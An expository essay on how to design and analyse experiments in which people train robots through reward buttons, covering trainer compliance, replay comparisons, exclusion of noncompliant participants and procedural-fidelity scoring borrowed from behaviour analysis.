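TAMER, COACH and strategy-aware learning each rest on an assumption about how people give feedback, but a robot can learn its task even when that assumption is false. Suppose 20 people train a robot like Nexi with a two-button remote, and 13 of them succeed. The experiment shows that people like these can often train this robot with these instructions and this interface, however they used the buttons. It doesn't show that the robot learned from judgements of its past actions, because some trainers may have pressed plus to make requests. The seven failures could have happened because the algorithm is poor or because the trainers didn't give the kind of feedback it was designed for.

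### What researchers measure

Coroiu and colleagues searched the Scopus database for research from 2020 to 2025 on robots that learn from human feedback, screened 199 records and included 20 publications in their review. Eight measured how much feedback people gave, two measured whether it was correct, and one measured its timing. One study measured both amount and correctness, so the review lists only ten of the 20 publications under these three measures. None of the review's categories covers whether people followed their instructions.

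Some researchers may have checked compliance even though the review doesn't record it. For example, one of the 20 studies compared the noise in two kinds of rating, but the review doesn't list that study under correctness. The 20 studies also probably pay more attention to the trainers than most, because Coroiu and colleagues excluded work that used only simulated feedback and required each study to measure effects on both the robot and the people.

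The amount of feedback doesn't show how good it is. The Tetris trainers with the uncertainty chart gave far more feedback, but their programs didn't play detectably better. In the virtual workshop, the high share of positive ratings given on request was also misleading, because it hardly reflected how safe people had felt. In both cases, the researchers could detect the problem only because they had a second measure to compare with the feedback.

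Ten of the reviewed studies had fewer than 25 participants. If 13 of 20 trainers succeed, the success rate is 65%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 85%. If only ten of the trainers complied and nine of those succeeded, the interval for the compliant group runs from about 55% to almost 100%. A study of this size can show that a method works for some people, but it can't give a precise success rate for those who comply.

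### Two algorithms, two sets of feedback

Randomly assigning trainers to two algorithms gives a fair comparison, at least for someone who wants to know which one to install. But the algorithms soon behave differently, and trainers adapt to the learner, so the two groups give different feedback. Huang and colleagues found that people tend to give instructions after errors, so if algorithm B makes more mistakes than algorithm A in the first few minutes, its trainers may use their buttons for more requests. B then receives worse feedback and falls further behind, and A wins by a wide margin, although the two might have learned almost equally well from identical feedback.

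An experimenter can test this by recording the sessions and replaying each trainer's feedback to both programs. The table shows invented success rates for such a test.

| Source of the feedback | Program A learns the task | Program B learns the task |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded while people trained A | 80% | 75% |
| Recorded while people trained B | 65% | 60% |

In the live sessions, A succeeded 80% of the time and B 60%, a difference of 20 percentage points. When both programs received the same recordings, the difference was only 5 points. The other 15 points came from differences between the recordings, because people gave B less useful feedback or because B's behaviour gave them fewer useful things to comment on.

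Replay has serious limits, though, because the second program has to learn from another robot's actions and can't explore on its own. Suppose Nexi turned left in the recorded session and the trainer pressed minus. If the second program would have moved forward at that moment, the trainer never judged that choice. Replay suits COACH less well than TAMER, because praise for a clumsy robot's slight improvement would mislead a COACH program that already does better.

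A live trainer would also respond to the second program's mistakes, for example by punishing it if it started going in circles, but her recorded presses can't change. Replay is therefore good for comparing how programs process a fixed set of feedback, but an experimenter needs live sessions to find out how well people can train each program.

Another option is to script the robot's behaviour, as Huang and colleagues did. They warn that the results may not apply to teaching in person, where sessions can last longer and the robot may adapt as people teach it.

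### Help that the algorithm never receives

A trainer's speech can affect a robot that has no microphone if another person hears the trainer. If a trainer holding a remote calls out "no, left!", the program receives nothing, but an experimenter who hears her might restart the run early, move the object or glance at the minus button. If the robot then does better, the paper would report the improvement as an effect of the reward.

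A hidden operator can have a much larger influence because the operator may control what the robot does next. In Austermann's pilot study, the operator was supposed to make AIBO respond to speech, which suited a study of how people talk to a robot. But if researchers use an operator to test whether a robot can learn from two buttons, the operator should receive only the button signals. Otherwise the test measures what a person can work out from the trainer's words and tone, which may be far more than the algorithm could learn from the buttons. The simplest precaution is to put the operator in another room, unable to see or hear the trainer.

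Trainers can also help the robot by changing the task. In the Nexi sessions, the trainer could move the object the robot was learning to approach. One button on his remote switched learning off, and another both switched it off and made the robot stand still. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that he taught different behaviours through both the reward and his interaction with the environment.

None of this broke a rule, but a trainer who keeps moving the object to places where the robot needs practice is choosing what the robot works on as well as rewarding it. If another robot learned more slowly with objects that stayed in place, the comparison wouldn't show whether that robot's algorithm made worse use of reward.

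### An expert or a program as the trainer

Knox trained all five of Nexi's behaviours himself. The first took about 27 minutes of active training, and the other four took between 4.7 and 9.5 minutes each. By then, the team had added the alarm for lost objects, and Knox had changed his teaching strategy and had another half day of practice. The later behaviours may also have been easier to teach. Nobody can separate these causes, so the shorter times don't show how quickly a newcomer would improve.

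The sessions show that a person can teach a physical robot several behaviours through reward. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated the system with only one trainer, and they call for work with many more. That trainer was an expert, who knew which signals the program could use and when to send them, and who could recognise a technical fault that a novice might mistake for disobedience. His success is good evidence that the system can work, but only weak evidence that a customer could use it.

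Recruiting more people doesn't solve this problem if they are all unusual in the same way. Even the larger studies that Coroiu and colleagues reviewed did not represent the robots' intended users, and the team recruited participants for its own virtual reality experiment from inside its research institute. These participants may understand the purpose of a feedback button better than a warehouse worker would, but they may know less about working alongside a robot.

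Some researchers replace the trainer with a simulated teacher, a program that supplies feedback according to a formula. It can provide thousands of judgements without tiring, which is useful early in development. Coroiu and colleagues cite four studies that used synthetic feedback before feedback from real people. A simulated teacher usually responds at once and never uses reward to make a request, so it follows the protocol perfectly unless someone programs it to make errors.

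Success with a simulated teacher that always follows the protocol shows that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold. A human trainer might get better results, because a person might notice a promising attempt that the formula scores as a failure. Researchers can also add departures from the protocol one at a time. For example, they could make the simulated teacher use rewards to make requests in 10%, 20% and 40% of cases, and see at what rate learning breaks down. To know whether real trainers reach that rate, they would still have to measure how often people make requests this way, and whether they do so at random or mainly when the robot is stuck.

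### 65% or 90%?

When researchers do check compliance, they have to decide how to treat the people who did not follow the protocol. Suppose 100 people train a robot, half of them comply, and the algorithm succeeds with 90% of the compliant trainers and 40% of the others.

| | Robot learned | Robot did not learn | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| Departed from the protocol | 20 | 30 | 40% |
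| Everyone | 65 | 35 | 65% |

If the researchers include everyone, they report a success rate of 65%. This is the relevant figure for predicting how many similar people will succeed when given the robot and its instructions. If the researchers exclude the people who departed from the protocol, they report 90%, which is the success rate among people who complied.

It is tempting to read the 90% as the success rate if everyone complied, but the two groups may differ in other ways. The compliant trainers may be more patient or better at spotting the robot's mistakes, and might have done well under any protocol. To estimate the effect of compliance, researchers could randomly give some people extra practice in following the rules. Suppose 80% of those people comply and 74% succeed, compared with 50% and 65% without the practice. For every 100 people, the practice produces 30 more compliant trainers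 and 9 more successes. The estimated effect of complying, for the people whom the practice persuaded, is

(74 − 65) / (80 − 50) = 0.30

or 30 percentage points. This is much less than the 50 points between 90% and 40%. If complying helped all the other trainers by the same 30 points, their success rate would be 70%, and the rate for everyone would be 80%. The calculation assumes that practice helps only by increasing compliance. If it also makes people better at judging the robot, the true effect of complying is smaller still.

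Excluding noncompliant trainers can also reverse a comparison between algorithms. Suppose a second algorithm succeeds with 75% of compliant trainers and 70% of the others, and half of its trainers comply too. Its overall success rate is 72.5%, higher than the first algorithm's 65%. After exclusions, its rate is 75%, lower than the first algorithm's 90%. An experimenter who reports only the rates after exclusions would recommend the algorithm that works less well across all participants.

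The result becomes even less reliable when researchers decide whom to exclude after seeing who succeeded. Suppose they look for departures from the protocol only in the 35 failed sessions. They remove the 30 people they find, but keep the 20 who departed from it and still succeeded. They then report 65 successes among 70 people, or 93%, which is higher than the rate among people who complied. They could do this in good faith, since a failed session prompts people to look for an explanation.

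### Errors in delivering reward to people

Practitioners of applied behaviour analysis teach skills or reduce harmful behaviour by controlling what follows a person's actions. Like a robot's trainer, a parent or therapist may have to give a reward at exactly the right moment and withhold it otherwise. In this field, procedural fidelity is the degree to which people carry out a procedure as written. A person makes an error of commission by doing something the protocol doesn't prescribe, such as rewarding the wrong action, and an error of omission by failing to do something it does prescribe.

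*Parametric evaluation of procedural fidelity level with combined errors during differential reinforcement* (O'Neill, Rey and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such errors matter when people are the learners. Eleven people clicked on a black circle to earn points. Then the rule changed without warning, and they earned a point for every two seconds without a click. A computer delivered the points and was programmed to make errors. At 80% fidelity, each click had a one-in-five chance of wrongly earning a point, and each two-second pause had a one-in-five chance of earning nothing.

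| Programmed fidelity | Sessions in which clicking fell by at least 80% | Median change in clicking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 of 22 | −93.5% |
| 80% | 17 of 22 | −91.5% |
| 60% | 13 of 21 | −94% |
| 40% | 7 of 20 | −54.5% |
| 20% | 2 of 22 | −5.5% |

Perfect fidelity did no better than 80% or 60% fidelity. It always came first in a session, when people still had to discover the new rule, and this may have lowered its results. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only the 20% level differed significantly from perfect fidelity.

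These thresholds don't carry over to robots. At 60% fidelity, someone who clicked once a second would earn an average of 0.4 points per second, because four in ten clicks earned a point. Someone who never clicked would average 0.6 points every two seconds, or 0.3 per second. A program that maximised points would therefore learn to click, but most people kept their clicking low, perhaps because the errorless phase had already taught them to stop. The computer's errors were also random, whereas human trainers often repeat the same error.

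The type of error can matter more than the total number. In the earlier experiment reported in *Effects of Treatment Integrity Failures During Differential Reinforcement of Alternative Behavior*, St Peter Pipkin, Vollmer and Sloman (2010) gave students two buttons and tried to shift their clicks from one to the other. According to the summary by O'Neill and colleagues, leaving out earned rewards did little harm even at 20% fidelity. But when the program rewarded unwanted clicks, whether or not it also left out earned rewards, those clicks were frequent at 40% and 20% fidelity. If a robot does not learn from the absence of feedback, a missed press should likewise do less damage than a reward for the wrong action.

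O'Neill and colleagues also show how excluding participants can affect a result. They decided in advance to exclude anyone whose clicking did not decrease by the end of the first errorless phase, which removed two of their 13 participants. As they point out, this partly guaranteed their finding that the errorless procedure worked at least once for all 11 remaining people. The rule suited a study of how errors weaken a procedure that works, but we can't use the same data to learn how often the procedure works in general.

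### Building a check into a robot experiment

A comprehension test is the easiest check. It should cover cases that people are likely to get wrong, such as "The robot is about to turn the wrong way. May you press minus now?" If everyone takes the test before the experimenter assigns them to an algorithm, excluding those who fail doesn't make the groups unequal. The experimenter should still report how many failed, because a protocol that half of the applicants can't understand is unlikely to suit the public.

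Someone can pass the test and still be unable to apply the rule quickly enough. *Training University Psychology Students to Teach Multiple Skills to Children with Autism* describes students who learned a structured teaching procedure. Before training, three of them carried out 1%, 40% and 1% of its steps correctly. After three sessions with immediate feedback, each reached at least 96%. Robot trainers could similarly practise on recorded behaviour until they reach a set standard, although few robot tasks have such well-defined steps.

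The experimenter needs recordings of the whole room to detect speech or gestures. Video should show the robot and the trainer's face and hands, audio should include the experimenter, and the recordings should share a clock with the reward log. A rater can then see, for example, that the trainer said "go on" just before she pressed plus, which makes it much more likely that she meant the press as a request than as praise.

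Raters also need written rules for what counts as an error, and they need to count signals that the protocol forbids separately from signals it doesn't mention. In interviews for *The Complexity of Procedural Fidelity in Precision Teaching*, practitioners of a teaching method based on timed practice mentioned omissions most often, but they also reported people giving verbal feedback or coaching during the timed practice. Trainers who call out advice to a robot are doing something similar, but whether this is an error depends on their instructions.

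Raters can check many rules without knowing the ideal reward. They can see whether a press came after the action had finished, or whether the trainer used only the remote.

The score itself is simple. *Relative reinforcer efficacy and persistence in extinction are significantly correlated* describes a checklist on which observers mark each part of a session "yes" if the researcher carried it out as described and "no" otherwise:

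fidelity = 100 × yes / (yes + no)

Suppose a protocol requires a press after 60 of a robot's 100 actions and silence after the other 40. A trainer gives 48 of the required presses and stays silent 36 of the 40 times she should. Her fidelity is 80% for presses, 90% for silence and 84% overall. Another trainer could score 84% by giving all 60 presses but staying silent only 24 times. Most of the first trainer's errors are missed presses, which leave the robot without information, while all 16 of the second trainer's errors are rewards the robot shouldn't have received. Reporting only overall fidelity would hide this difference.

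Compliance is also hard to judge from few opportunities. In one phase of the O'Neill experiment, a participant clicked only once. The computer was set to handle 40% of clicks correctly, but it happened to get that one right, so the measured fidelity for clicks was 100%. If a robot makes only one mistake, its trainer's response is equally weak evidence of how she responds to mistakes in general.

A second rater should score part of the recordings independently. For *Evaluating the Feasibility of Methods of Live Data Collection for Sociability Assessments*, one observer marked every ten-second interval as containing an error or not, and another did the same from video for a quarter to a third of the sessions. High agreement can be misleading when errors are rare. If two raters each flag 5% of presses at random, they agree 90.5% of the time, because they nearly always agree that nothing was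 wrong. If they actually agree on 95% of presses, a common correction for chance gives

(0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47

which is less than half of the possible improvement over chance. It is therefore more informative to report separately how often they agree about the errors.

The raters shouldn't know whether the robot learned its task, and the experimenter should write down the exclusion rules before the first session. The rules might allow exclusions for a failed comprehension test, a lost recording or a fidelity score below a fixed value. The algorithm may cause a low score, because a frustrating robot can lead people to depart from the protocol. Experimenters who exclude people for low scores should therefore report the results with and without them.

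These checks take time, and even behaviour analysts often skip them. *Interobserver agreement and procedural fidelity* (2023) covers experiments published in two of the field's journals from 2017 to 2021. Only 54.7% of the relevant articles included a measure of procedural fidelity, and fewer than a fifth of those reported whether a second observer agreed with it. A small robotics group could start by giving the comprehension test, filming sessions and scoring a random sample of them.

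### Departures as part of the test

One objection to enforcing compliance is that a robot in someone's home will meet people who skip the instructions, talk to it and press plus to encourage it. On this view, the experiment should include these departures from the protocol, and removing them by training or excluding participants makes the robot look better than it is. The checks may also change the behavior they measure, since people who see a camera and have just answered questions about the rules will probably follow them more carefully than they would at home.

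The objection is right that if the purpose is to predict how a product will perform, the main result should include everyone who received it, even those who gave up or gave no feedback. For that purpose, the experiment should also omit the comprehension test, unless customers will have to take one. But an experimenter can still measure compliance by giving people ordinary instructions, letting them teach as they like and scoring the recordings afterwards.

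Measuring compliance also matters for the product, because 65% is the success rate when half of the people comply. If only 20% of customers comply, and the success rates of 90% and 40% don't change, the overall rate falls to 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50%. Those two rates could change too, since customers may ignore the instructions in different ways than laboratory volunteers do. Even so, a manufacturer who knows only the 65% can't tell whether to expect such a fall, or whether better instructions would be worth the cost.
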